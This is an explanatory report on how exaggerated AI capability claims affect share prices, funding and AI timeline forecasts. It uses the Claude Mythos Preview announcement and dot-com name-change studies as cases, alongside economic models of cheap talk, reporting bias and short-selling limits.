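# How inflated capability claims distort investment and forecasting signals about AI progress

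## How claims about AI reach investors and forecasters

Forecasters of artificial intelligence try to estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability, such as doing a software engineer's job unaided. Researchers provide some direct evidence by running the systems on test problems and counting how many they solve. But the leading companies keep some of their strongest systems private, and test scores alone do not show when AI will reach a given ability, so forecasters also look at share prices, funding rounds, revenue, company announcements and each other's opinions. Each of these is a *signal*, something observable from which people infer the state of AI progress.

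All of these signals reflect what companies claim as well as what their systems can do. A *capability claim* is a public statement about what an AI system can do, or about how much a firm uses or builds AI. *Hype* is the part of a claim, or of the response to it, that goes beyond the evidence available at the time. A claim that later proves right can therefore have been hype when the firm made it, and a careful claim can still lead to hype in the response.

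In April 2026 the shoe company Allbirds announced a move into AI computing, and its shares rose 582 percent in a day. Forecasters can learn very little about AI from that jump. Lamont points out in *Name changes as a bubble symptom* that strange price moves are common among tiny companies at any time, and that Allbirds was worth $148 million even after the jump, against $4.8 trillion for the chip maker Nvidia. He still counts the episode as minor evidence about investors, because in 1999 the wild prices of tiny internet companies were one clue that investors were also overvaluing Cisco, a large company with a real business.

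### One claim, from announcement to forecast

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not release the model to the public. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company claimed a "leap" in the ability to find and exploit software flaws, and said the model had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Outsiders could check only a few of these at the time, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that its maintainers had already repaired. For many others, Anthropic published a cryptographic fingerprint and promised the details after a fix.

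Investors had reacted before the announcement. According to Webull's *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk*, a news item on a brokerage's site, shares in the security firm CrowdStrike fell 7 percent in one session in late March, after the magazine Fortune first reported on the model. They gained 6.2 percent when Anthropic named CrowdStrike as a launch partner. On 9 April, the main index of US software shares was down 3.1 percent, and CrowdStrike was among four security firms whose shares had fallen between 4.7 and 7.7 percent by mid-morning, according to Reuters' *US software stocks fall as Anthropic’s new AI model revives disruption fears* (2026). CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* said the fall might be surprising, since some of the firms were partners in the project. It is less surprising given that investors had to judge how the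 model would affect security firms' profits, which a very capable model could plausibly raise or lower.

Anthropic's own valuation also rose, from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in a new funding round in late May. Fortune (2026) listed the debut of Mythos among the reasons, along with a surge in consumer users, businesses' adoption of the coding tool Claude Code, and growth in annualised revenue from $10 billion to more than $47 billion in about five months. Nobody can say how much of the $585 billion increase came from the Mythos claim.

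Journalists and commentators meanwhile spread the claim to a wider public. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours posted an explainer video within days, and critics soon complained that it and the press had exaggerated. The organisation's podcast host, Wiblin, responded in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, putting himself at "50/50" on that criticism.

Independent testing gave a more mixed picture than either camp. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the model completed in 3 of 10 attempts and no earlier model had finished. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute, a UK government body, would not say whether the model could attack a well-defended one. In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the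 public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that the model was about seven months ahead of the previous trend at writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a known flaw. The model's advantage at finding flaws was unclear, because the project had also brought a surge of spending on the search. Anthropic had claimed advances in both skills in the same sentence. Software shares moved within two days of that sentence, and Epoch AI's review appeared nine weeks after it.

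The claim reached published forecasts mainly through one number. In the model's system card, a long technical report, Anthropic published the results of a survey in which technical staff estimated how much more productive they were with the model than with no AI help. The geometric mean of their estimates was about fourfold. Anthropic itself put the effect on the overall pace of AI progress below twofold, since research also needs computing power for experiments. It added that several major research contributions credited to the model in early reports had proved smaller when someone checked them. In some of these cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan a human had specified.

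Forecasters took up the fourfold productivity figure. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to the system card from the AI safety group Redwood Research, considers how the figure would affect the timeline for Automated Coder, a milestone that many forecasts target. Automated Coder is the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A true fourfold speed-up would move the post's median estimate for the milestone from four years away to about 1.3 years. The post's best guess at the real speed-up was about 1.55 times, so its forecast did not change.

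The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, used the figure but discounted it. Its members were already shortening their forecasts before the announcement. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, so Mythos did not cause that change. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) presented the fourfold survey result alongside several lower estimates, and Kokotajlo settled on a present speed-up of 2. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, drew on Anthropic's own evaluation of Mythos when it compared *AI 2027* with events.

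### What forecasters use each signal for

The signals along this route fall into three groups, and forecasters want different things from each.

Forecasters can draw on share prices, company valuations, funding rounds and spending on data centres. A share price reflects investors' collective estimate of a company's future profits, backed with money. Spending helps forecasters estimate computing power, because it determines how many chips developers will have for training new models. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model takes an estimate of future computing power as an input, and Halstead notes that he now expects more AI capital spending than he did when the team last updated that input.

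Company statements include announcements, regulatory filings, revenue figures and system cards. Forecasters depend on them most for systems they cannot test themselves. Redwood Research complained that Anthropic's staff survey was almost the only direct public evidence of how much Mythos was speeding up research, and that Anthropic had published neither the question nor how long staff spent answering it. The wording matters because "four times more productive" could mean that the company gains as much as if every employee worked at four times normal speed. It could also mean that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, which is a much weaker claim if some of those tasks were trivial ones nobody would have bothered with before.

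Expert judgment covers published forecasts, surveys, analysts' ratings and testers' verdicts. Forecasters use it to fill in quantities that nobody has measured. Kokotajlo, for example, estimates that the AI speed-up is growing more slowly than his own reading of the data suggests, partly because he defers to two researchers he respects. The groups also overlap, since a staff survey is expert judgment that a company has collected, summarised and chosen to publish.

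### Capability, use and revenue

Readers of these signals need to distinguish what a system can do, how widely people use it, and how much money it earns. Mythos Preview, for example, was the strongest model of its time at writing exploits, but few could use it. Anthropic counted about 50 partners in its *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May. The model also earned little at first because Anthropic was covering up to $100 million of the partners' usage. The $47 billion of annualised revenue that Anthropic reported the same month must have come overwhelmingly from other models.

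Heavier use of AI can also be mistaken for greater capability. Epoch AI found that the number of serious software flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. A much better model could explain the increase, but so could the same organisations paying for far more searching with models that were already good, and the count cannot distinguish between the two.

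Forecasters sometimes use revenue as a stand-in for capability. The method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* relies on the leading developer's revenue having grown about tenfold for every 15 points on an index that combines many AI tests. The three forecasters extend that curve and guess what revenue would correspond to Automated Coder. They acknowledge that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company gives to customers instead of research, neither of which shows what the models can do. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, but the forecasters assumed that this would slow soon and used a rate of five- to sevenfold a year.

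### Bias, noise and shared error

*Bias* is the average error of a signal, and *noise* is the scatter of its errors around that average. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy is biased, and averaging a week of readings does not reduce the error. Averaging does help if the scale is noisy, reading two kilos heavy on some mornings and two kilos light on others.

Staff surveys at AI companies are both noisy and biased. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* cites the equivalent survey for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its 16 respondents estimated productivity gains of 30 to 700 percent, with a mean of 152. If the highest estimate had been 150 instead of 700, the mean would have dropped by 34 percentage points. Bias is harder to detect from the data alone, and it can make the gain look too small as well as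 too large. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead think that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their speed-up. They also cite a study by METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, which found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR believed this figure was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

The three forecasters can partly correct for a flattering survey by using its growth and ignoring its level. Anthropic's reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain over working without AI (the speed-up minus one) rose from 0.25 to 3, which is more than three doublings. If employees always overstate that gain by the same proportion, the exaggeration cancels and the growth rate is sound. It doesn't cancel if their enthusiasm has grown or the question has changed. The forecast date also still depends on the level.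 In Kokotajlo's figures, Automated Coder arrives at a speed-up of 20 and the gain doubles every five months. Simple extrapolation then gives about 21 months if today's speed-up is 2, but about 13 if it is 4.

A *shared error* is a mistake that several signals have in common, so that their agreement looks like independent confirmation. Estimates whose errors move together provide little more evidence than a single estimate. Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident when three methods, based on the length of coding tasks AI can complete, the reported speed-up and revenue, "independently" gave basically the same date. But all three use the same forecasting model and projection of computing power, two rely heavily on figures from Anthropic, and one person guessed the parameters. The forecasters acknowledge in a note that their existing views may have subconsciously influenced their choices, though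 they tried not to look at results while making them.

Shared errors can also make forecasts too cautious. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used a new METR estimate to conclude that AI was already making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times faster. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast had given this less than a 4 percent chance. Their forecasts had all used the same model, so all of them were too slow. The revised forecasts, which put the arrival of an AI able to replace the best human researchers in 2027, rest mostly on METR's estimate. However, two of the cross-checks extrapolate from Anthropic's own figures on staff speed-up and automated tasks, and the forecasters warn that self-reports may be too bullish.

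### Measuring a price reaction

Share prices have one advantage over surveys, which is that every movement has a date. Economists exploit this with an *event study*, a comparison of prices around a dated event with what a benchmark predicts for those days. Suppose a company announces an AI product and its shares rise 12 percent that day. A matched firm, of similar size and in the same industry but with no announcement, rises 4 percent. The *abnormal return* is the difference, 8 percentage points. The *cumulative abnormal return*, or CAR, is the sum of the daily abnormal returns over a window around the event:

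| Trading day | Company | Matched firm | Abnormal return | CAR so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before | +2% | +1% | +1 | +1 |
| Announcement | +12% | +4% | +8 | +9 |
| Day after | −3% | −1% | −2 | +7 |

The three-day cumulative abnormal return (CAR) is 7 percentage points. This simply adds the percentages, although returns compound. Compounding would give 6.8 here, and the gap becomes serious only when prices double or treble.

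The measured market reaction depends on the researcher's choice of window and benchmark, as the Mythos case shows. A window that opened on 7 April would miss CrowdStrike's 7 percent fall in March, when the news leaked. Subtracting the software index's 3.1 percent loss on 9 April from the security firms' losses leaves abnormal returns of about −1.6 to −4.6 percentage points. But the same news was pushing down the rest of the index, so the subtraction removes part of the effect. A benchmark unaffected by the news would show a larger reaction.

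Noise in daily returns also makes an announcement's effect hard to measure. If a tiny company's abnormal return has a daily standard deviation of 6 percentage points, a jump of 8 points is unremarkable, but the same jump would be extraordinary for a large company with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Researchers therefore average over many events. Averaging across a hundred tiny companies reduces the standard deviation from 6 points to 0.6, provided that their errors are unrelated, which is doubtful if all hundred made their announcements in the same boom.

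They also follow the shares to look for a *reversal*, the later loss of some or all of an initial price gain. If the company in the table had abnormal returns adding up to −5 over the next two months, its CAR would fall from 7 to 2. Allbirds lost a good part of its jump within a day. Axios' *With Allbirds AI pivot, a familiar strategy takes flight* reported the shares up a little over 300 percent at the next close. A reversal with no fresh bad news suggests that investors overreacted. The lack of a reversal is weaker evidence that they didn't, because a price can stay high when the claim was true, when the company used the attention to raise money and build something, or when investors have not yet found out that they were wrong.

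## Why firms inflate claims and how much a reader can recover

Managers usually gain when investors think well of their firm. Investors know this, so they have reason to discount flattering claims, and managers have reason to allow for that discount when they decide how much to exaggerate. Economists have modelled this exchange since the early 1980s. Their models differ on how much truth a reader can recover from a claim, mainly because they make different assumptions about what the speaker loses by exaggerating and how well the reader knows the speaker's motives.

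### When claims cost nothing

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for statements that cost the speaker nothing and that the listener cannot check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something and a receiver who acts on the sender's report. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only the range in which the truth lies.

Suppose an AI company knows what share of a list of tasks its model can do, and outsiders think every share from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. The company wants outsiders to believe a figure 10 points above the truth. If outsiders took exact figures at face value, the company would add 10 points. Once they learned to subtract the 10 points, the company would add more, so nobody could trust an exact figure. But outsiders can trust a choice between "below 30 percent" and "above 30 percent". They estimate 15 percent when they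 hear "below" and 65 percent when they hear "above". A company whose model does 20 percent of the tasks would like them to believe 30. Since 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is, the company does best by truthfully saying "below".

When the gap between the truth and what the company wants people to believe is 10 points, at most two categories can work. A gap of 1 point allows up to seven, and a gap of 25 points or more allows only one, so outsiders learn nothing. Crawford and Sobel proved in general that communication can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer. Part of their proof that such equilibria exist was faulty, but Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired it and confirmed the theorem.

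This model applies to a speaker who wants to mislead by a limited amount. A company that wants the highest possible share price would always choose the most flattering category, however weak its product, so investors would ignore its statement. Such a company's claims can inform investors only if exaggerating has some downside for the company.

### Inflating results without fooling anyone

Managers can also raise current profits by giving up long-term projects. In *Takeover Threats and Managerial Myopia*, Stein (1988) modeled why managers who fear a takeover do this. If shareholders know less than the manager does, a temporary fall in earnings can push the share price below the firm's real worth, letting a raider buy the firm cheaply. In *AI Washing*, Li (2025) used this model to explain why some firms exaggerate or invent their use of AI, and found that firms whose managers' pay depends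 more on the share price tend to talk more about AI without hiring to match.

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) showed that managers would inflate current earnings even when investors see through the tactic, which many economists had doubted. In the paper's model, a manager can raise this year's earnings by secretly "borrowing" from next year's, for example by raising prices and losing customers later. Investors cannot observe the borrowing, but they use current earnings to forecast future earnings.

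For example, suppose the discount rate is 10 percent and investors raise their forecast of every future year's earnings by 50 cents for each extra dollar they see today. The extra dollar then adds $5 to the value of the shares (0.50 ÷ 0.10). A manager who plans to sell 5 percent of their holding gets 25 cents of that $5, on top of the dollar itself. The manager will therefore give up as much as $1.45 of next year's earnings to show one more dollar now. A manager who didn't care about the current share price would give up no more than $1.10.

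In general, the most a manager will sacrifice next year for an extra dollar today is

(1 + i) / (1 − s) × (1 + sw/i),

where i is the discount rate, s is the fraction of the shares that the manager sells, and w is the weight that investors put on the latest earnings.

Investors work out how much borrowing from future earnings to expect and subtract it, so the share price is right. Managers still can't stop, because investors would subtract the usual amount from an honest report too and undervalue the firm. Stein compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, since everyone would be better off if managers didn't inflate and investors didn't discount, but each manager would then have a reason to inflate.

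The pressure grows with w, so managers have the most reason to inflate the numbers investors rely on most. Stein thought young technology firms would feel less pressure to inflate earnings, because their current earnings reveal little about their future. By the same logic, an AI company would feel more pressure to inflate the figures investors do use to judge it, such as test scores or annualised revenue.

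### Working out the bias in a report

In Stein's model, investors know exactly how much managers care about the share price. The accounting researchers Paul Fischer and Robert Verrecchia dropped this assumption in their 2000 model. *Reporting Bias* (Nguyen, 2015), a set of lecture slides, explains their model step by step. In the simplified version below, the manager knows the firm's value exactly.

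Let v be the firm's value, measured relative to what investors expected, so that its average is zero. The variance σv² measures how uncertain investors are about v. The manager reports r = v + b, where b is the bias.

The manager gains x for every unit added to the share price and loses cb²/2 from the bias, perhaps through a higher risk of lawsuits or a damaged reputation. The manager knows x, but investors know only its average, μ, and its variance, σx².

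Suppose that the price rises by β when the report rises by one unit. A little more bias then brings the manager βx per unit and costs cb per unit. The manager exaggerates until the two are equal, which gives

b = βx/c.

So investors see r = v + βx/c. The variance of the report has one part that comes from the truth, σv², and another that comes from the manager's motives, β²σx²/c². The best response to a report is to move one's estimate by the share of the variance that comes from the truth:

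β = σv² / (σv² + β²σx²/c²).

Investors also subtract the average bias, βμ/c, so the price is P = β(r − βμ/c). The manager's exaggeration depends on how investors respond, and their response depends on the exaggeration, so β appears on both sides of the equation for β. Only one value of β satisfies it.

Suppose σv², c and the average incentive μ all equal 1. If investors know the incentive exactly, σx² is zero and β is 1. The manager inflates the report by 1, investors subtract 1, and the price equals v. The exaggeration lowers the manager's payoff by ½ without raising the price, which is the trap Stein described.

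If investors are uncertain about the incentive, with σx² = 1, the equation becomes β³ + β = 1, so β is about 0.68. Average inflation is also about 0.68. The price is 0.68 × (r − 0.68), and about 32 percent of the investors' original uncertainty, measured as variance, remains after the report.

Investors cannot remove the remaining uncertainty by reading more carefully. A manager who doesn't care about the share price reports a firm worth 1.5 as 1.5. A manager with an incentive of 2 reports a firm worth 0.14 as 1.5 too. Investors price both firms at 0.56, so they undervalue the honest firm by 0.94 and overvalue the other by 0.42. The discount is right on average, but it can be badly wrong for a company that has made a real advance and described it plainly.

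Some managers gain from this uncertainty. In the example, a manager with more than twice the average incentive to exaggerate gains from having the option, because investors subtract too little of the inflation. A manager with exactly the average incentive loses about 0.23 from it, because investors subtract all of the inflation and the manager still bears the penalty for exaggerating.

### What a credulous reader loses

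The next table compares readers when investors are uncertain about the incentive. Mean squared error is the average of the squared errors, so it includes both bias and noise.

| How the reader treats the report | Average error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it and assumes v = 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Believes it, while other investors discount it | +0.68 | 0.93 |
| Subtracts the average inflation of 0.68 | 0 | 0.47 |
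| Subtracts 0.68, then multiplies by 0.68 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Believes it, as do all other investors | +1.00 | 2.00 |

If only one reader takes the report at face value, that reader does hardly better than someone who never reads it. If every reader takes it at face value, the price responds fully to the report, so managers exaggerate more, and these readers have twice the error of someone who ignores it.

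Readers can correct only for exaggeration they can predict, so uncertainty about a firm's motives leaves some error in their estimates. Averaging many firms' reports reduces that error if the firms' incentives to exaggerate vary independently, but not if a boom has raised them all at once.

In the model, average inflation was 1 when investors knew the manager's incentive but only 0.68 when they didn't, because they trusted the report less and the price responded less to it. A drop in exaggeration may therefore mean claims have become less informative. In *How Much Does The Market Know* (2019), better information about managers' incentives also leads to more bias, while better information about the firm itself leads to less, because investors then depend less on the manager's report.

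Independent tests of an AI system are information of the second kind. If a test halves σv² before the company reports, β falls from 0.68 to 0.59 and average inflation falls with it. The variance left after the report also drops, from 0.32 to 0.21, so readers know more.

### When readers misjudge the incentive

These corrections work only if readers know the average incentive. Suppose investors think it is 1, but a boom has raised it to 2. Managers inflate their reports by 1.36 on average, investors still subtract 0.68, and prices end up 0.47 too high. If investors were certain that the incentive was 1, they would follow the report one for one, and the error would be 1.

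Readers can estimate how much a firm usually inflates its claims from how its past claims turned out, but the estimate becomes outdated when the firm's incentives change, for example when it prepares to list its shares. Investors can also overcorrect. If they expect an incentive to inflate of 2 and the true average is 1, they underprice firms.

### When exaggeration is nearly free

The example set the cost parameter c at 1. If c falls to 0.1, β falls to 0.2, average inflation rises from 0.68 to 2, and 80 percent of the original uncertainty remains after the report. Making exaggeration easier in this way leaves readers more uncertain only if they don't know the firm's incentive exactly. If they do, they can subtract a large bias as easily as a small one.

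*Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) extends Crawford and Sobel's model by letting the sender also use messages that are costly to falsify. As that cost shrinks towards zero, the outcome converges to that of pure cheap talk.

Some AI claims are riskier to inflate than others. An executive takes little risk in saying that AI will transform the business, since nobody can show that it won't. A company that misstates its revenue in a regulatory filing risks a lawsuit. Anthropic's claim that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws was somewhere in between. The company published cryptographic fingerprints of many of the flaws, which committed it to details that outsiders could check later and made those particular findings risky to invent. Calling the model's advance a "leap" carried less risk, because outsiders would have had to agree on how big a leap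 is to disprove it.

### Selling to more credulous buyers

In the reporting-bias model, all investors make the correct deduction and the price equals their best estimate. Some real investors don't make this deduction, and managers can target them. Baker and Wurgler (2002), in *A Catering Theory of Dividends*, called this *catering*. In their theory, some investors have a changing and uninformed preference for certain shares, such as those that pay dividends. Better-informed investors can't fully correct the resulting prices, so managers give their firms whatever characteristic those investors with uninformed preferences currently favor.

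In their model, a manager adopts the characteristic if the immediate price gain exceeds k × λ/(1 − λ), where k is the long-run cost and λ is the weight the manager puts on long-run value. A manager with λ = 0.1 would adopt it even if the long-run cost were nearly nine times the price gain.

Baker and Wurgler tested the theory on US firms from 1962 to 2000. They measured the premium that investors paid for dividend-paying firms by comparing market values with book values. The previous year's premium explained about 60 percent of the annual variation in the rate at which non-paying firms began to pay dividends. When this rate was one standard deviation higher, dividend payers' returns were nine percentage points a year lower than other firms' over the next three years, which is consistent with investors having overpaid for them. Dividends have little to do with AI, but the theory carries over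 easily to company names, which cost much less to change. Baker and Wurgler mention the firms that added "dot com" to their names, and Lamont applies the idea to AI name changes such as the one Allbirds announced.

Their model also gives a rough idea of how far a price can drift from informed investors' valuation. Apart from a discount for risk, the price is an average of what enthusiasts and informed investors think the share is worth, weighted by how much risk each group will bear. If enthusiasts value a share at $140, informed investors value it at $100, and enthusiasts bear three-quarters of the risk, the price is about $130. A reader who treated this price as an informed estimate would be $30 too high.

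Investors may knowingly buy an overpriced share if they expect to resell it, even when nobody is especially credulous. Suppose two investors disagree about how much the next AI model matters to a company. If the model does well, Ann will value the share at $80 and Ben will value it at $120. If it does badly, Ann will value it at $60 and Ben at $40. Both think the two outcomes are equally likely, so Ann thinks the share is worth $70 to hold for good, and Ben thinks $80. But either would pay up to $90, because the owner can sell to Ben for $120 after good news and to Ann for $60 after bad news. The share can therefore sell for more than either of them thinks it is worth to hold. Harrison and Kreps described this "speculative premium" in 1978, and it depends on sceptics being unable to sell short freely.

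Managers can profit from the same buyers by selling shares. *Bubble Watch, Part 4*, by Lamont, gives the example of Pets.com. Its founders incorporated it in February 1999 and took it public a year later, and insiders could sell from August 2000. Lamont jokingly suggests that would-be imitators pick a name that will appeal to "the dumb money".

### Why short sellers leave overpricing in place

To sell short, an investor borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back at a lower price. In the example with the enthusiasts, the informed investors' short selling holds the price at $130. If they couldn't sell short, only the enthusiasts would trade and the price would rise to about $140.

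*Short Sale Constraints and Overpricing* (Lamont, 2005) explains why short selling is often difficult. The short seller must find an owner willing to lend the shares, usually pays for the loan in some form, and may have to return the shares at any time. Small companies' shares are the hardest to borrow, and most mutual funds never sell short. If selling short a share worth $100 costs $1, short sellers have no reason to act until the price passes $101. If it costs $1 a day, they lose money unless the price falls by at least $1 a day, so the price can stay far above $100.

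The clearest case came in March 2000, when the network company 3Com sold a small part of its subsidiary Palm to the public. 3Com kept 95 percent and planned to give it to its own shareholders within the year, at about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm closed its first day at $95.06, so a 3Com share should have been worth at least $145. Instead it fell to $81.81. The two prices implied that the rest of 3Com, a profitable business, was worth minus $22 billion. The mispricing was easy to calculate, but shorting Palm was expensive or, for many investors, impossible.

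Lamont and Charles Jones also studied New York shares from 1926 to 1933, when brokers borrowed some of them in a public market with published costs. Shares that newly appeared in this market, usually because they had become hard to borrow elsewhere, returned 1 to 2 percent a month less than shares of similar size over the next year. Lamont then looked at 266 firms that had sued, threatened or otherwise fought short sellers between 1977 and 2002. Their abnormal returns were about −2 percent a month in the following year and stayed negative after that. Both samples consist of unusual shares, so they show how large overpricing can get in extreme cases but give little evidence of how common it is.

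Borrowing costs cannot explain the high prices of large technology firms in 1999 and 2000, because most large companies' shares are easy to borrow. Lamont and Stein found that short selling of Nasdaq shares fell as the index rose. One likely reason is that investors who short overvalued shares too early lose money if prices keep rising. In *Bubble Watch, Part 4*, Lamont notes that an investor who correctly judged internet shares to be wildly overvalued in February 1999, and sold them short, would then have seen the Nasdaq index double.

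Fund managers have particular reason to avoid this risk, since clients may withdraw their money after a loss before learning whether the bet was sound. Baker and Wurgler (2011), in *Behavioral Corporate Finance*, compare them with company managers. A finance chief who issues shares at $50 and then sees the price double may regret not having waited, but won't lose their job over it. A fund manager who sold the same shares short at $50 could lose clients and perhaps their career. The company is therefore the most natural seller of its own overpriced shares.

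Short sellers do sometimes act quickly. According to S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026), they responded rapidly and aggressively when Allbirds shares rose from $2.49 on 14 April to a high of $16.99 by 16 April. But someone who had sold short at $5, already twice the starting price, would have been losing about $12 a share at the peak. Short sellers had also already been getting scarcer. Bloomberg's *Dan Loeb Says ‘Lost Art of Short Selling’ Is Making a Comeback* (2026) attributed the decline to the long rise in US share prices, threats from regulators and unpredictable retail traders, though Loeb, a hedge fund manager, thought the practice was reviving.

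Sceptics of private companies are even more constrained. When investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, its shares were not listed on any exchange, so sceptics had no ordinary way to borrow and sell them. They could bet against listed companies with similar prospects or decline to take part in the funding round.

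## Dot-com name changes, 1998 to 2001

In 1998 and 1999, dozens of small American companies added ".com" to their names. A new name can suggest that a firm belongs to a promising industry, but by itself it doesn't change the firm's products or income. Economists could therefore use the name-change announcements to measure how much investors would pay for the suggestion.

The trick of renaming a company to lure investors is older than the Internet. Lamont retells a case from Burton Malkiel's book *A Random Walk Down Wall Street*, in which American Music Guild, a door-to-door seller of phonographs and records, renamed itself Space-Tone around 1960 before going public. Its shares rose sevenfold within a few weeks.

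### Measuring the jump

The finance professors Michael Cooper and Raghavendra Rau began their research on dot-com names at a party at Rau's house, where they discussed a Wall Street Journal article on firms whose shares had jumped after they adopted such names. Rau says in Singh's interview *Raghavendra Rau On Insights From Behavioral Finance* (2025) that they found 30 examples on a computer in 15 minutes. His wife then made them return to their guests, so they left a doctoral student to continue the search, and he became a co-author.

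Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, started with 147 name changes and kept 95 after screening. They sorted these firms into four categories by their involvement with the Internet: firms whose whole business was already online, firms with some Internet business, firms moving into Internet business, and firms whose main business was unrelated to the Internet.

The benchmark was a set of control firms whose shares traded at similar prices. Matching on price matters because the *bid-ask spread*, the gap between what a dealer pays for a share and what the dealer charges for it, can inflate measured returns. The spread on the renamed firms averaged 24 percent. If a dealer buys at 88 cents and sells at $1.12, and the last customer on Monday sells while the last customer on Tuesday buys, the recorded price rises 27 percent, though nobody has changed their mind about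 the firm. The opposite order produces a fall of 21 percent. Because the rise is bigger than the fall, random switching between the two prices gives an average gain of about 1.5 percent a day, which adds up to 89 percentage points over 61 trading days.

A control firm with the same bid-ask spread would show the same false gain, so subtracting its return removes the error. The two spreads must match closely when the window is long. If the control's spread were half as wide, about 5.5 points of false gain would remain after five days, but about 67 would remain after 61 days. Rarely traded shares switch between bid and ask prices less often than this calculation assumes, so the real error would be smaller.

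The cumulative abnormal returns (CARs) were very large over every window:

| Trading days around the announcement | CAR |
|---|---|
| Announcement day and the day after | 18% |
| Two days before to two days after | 53% |
| Ten days around the announcement | 74% |
| 30 days before to 30 days after | 89% |

The two-day figure comes from Defanti's 2006 dissertation, which reviewed research on name changes. About two-thirds of the five-day gain fell outside those two days, perhaps because news of the change leaked or because the shares seldom traded and buyers needed several days to move the price. The five-day figure is the safest measure of the whole effect because it allows for some leakage and covers a period short enough to limit distortion from the bid-ask spread.

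### Did the firm's business matter?

Cooper and colleagues found that firms adopting dot-com names had similar stock gains around the announcement in all four categories of Internet involvement. If investors had been responding to real prospects, firms that sold their products online should have gained more than firms with no Internet business. Cooper and colleagues concluded that a "mere association with the Internet" was enough to raise a firm's value.

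This is the study's most important result, but it rests on little data, because only ten of the 95 firms were in the non-Internet category. The two-day figures give a rough estimate of the smallest difference the test could have detected. The average gain of 18 percent had a t-statistic (the average divided by its standard error) of 7.31, so the standard error was about 2.5 points. If that reflects the scatter between firms, individual gains had a standard deviation of about 24 points, and the difference between the ten firms and the other 85 had a standard error of about 8 points. A difference would then have to exceed about 16 points, nearly as much as the whole average gain, to be distinguishable from chance. If firms with no Internet business had gained 5 percent and the others 20, the test would probably not have detected the difference.

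There was no detectable difference in gains between the categories, but this does not establish that they gained equally. The evidence still counts against the idea that investors studied these firms carefully, since careful investors might not have bid up the non-Internet firms at all.

### How far the average can be trusted

A few extreme gains accounted for much of the 74 percent average. When the three researchers trimmed the most extreme returns, the estimate fell to 25 percent on one calculation and 42 percent on another. When they weighted each firm by its market value, they got 27 percent. These are still very large reactions to a new name, but they are a better guide than 74 percent to what a typical firm gained or how much money was involved.

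The wide spreads also limit what anyone could have earned. In the example above, an investor who bought at $1.12 would need the dealer's buying price to rise 27 percent, from 88 cents to $1.12, to break even. The spread may also have added to the measured jump. If trades before the announcement were an even mix of purchases and sales, and a rush of buyers then made every closing trade a purchase, the recorded price would rise by about 14 percent on average. That could explain much of the two-day gain of 18 percent, but only about a quarter of the five-day gain.

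Lamont notes that almost all of the 95 firms traded over the counter, through dealers rather than on the major exchanges. Prices there can move wildly on little trading, and short sellers can seldom correct them. The same name change might have had far less effect on the share price of a large company that professional investors followed.

Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau also looked at firms that took names unrelated to the Internet during the same period, and these firms had no comparable jump. Research on other periods is consistent with this. Defanti began with 814 name changes between 1987 and 2002 and dropped 631 because the firm had announced something else within the same seven trading days. Of the remaining firms, 129 had changed their name to change their image rather than because of something like a merger. Their abnormal return over three days was 2.2 percent, or 1.2 percent without the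 outliers. Mase (2009), in *The impact of name changes on company value*, described earlier American research as finding little effect, except for a small sample of dot-com firms.

### Hot months and a short follow-up

The average gain was 132 percent in months when many firms took dot-com names and 15 percent in months when few did. Baker and Wurgler's catering theory predicts this pattern. But many managers may also have renamed their firms at the same time because Internet firms had just received good news. The comparison by month cannot separate these explanations.

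Clustering also makes the averages less certain than they look, because firms that changed their names in the same hot month probably shared errors. Standard errors that treat every firm as independent, including the rough one calculated above, would then be too small.

The researchers called the increase in value "permanent" because they found no sign that the shares fell back afterward. But they followed the firms for only 120 trading days, which is less than six months. For a firm that changed its name in June 1999, the follow-up ended before Christmas. The Nasdaq index, which included most of the big technology shares, peaked in March 2000 and lost more than three-quarters of its value by October 2002. Most of the follow-up therefore took place while Internet share prices were still rising, so the lack of a reversal is weak evidence that the increase was permanent.

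### Dropping ".com"

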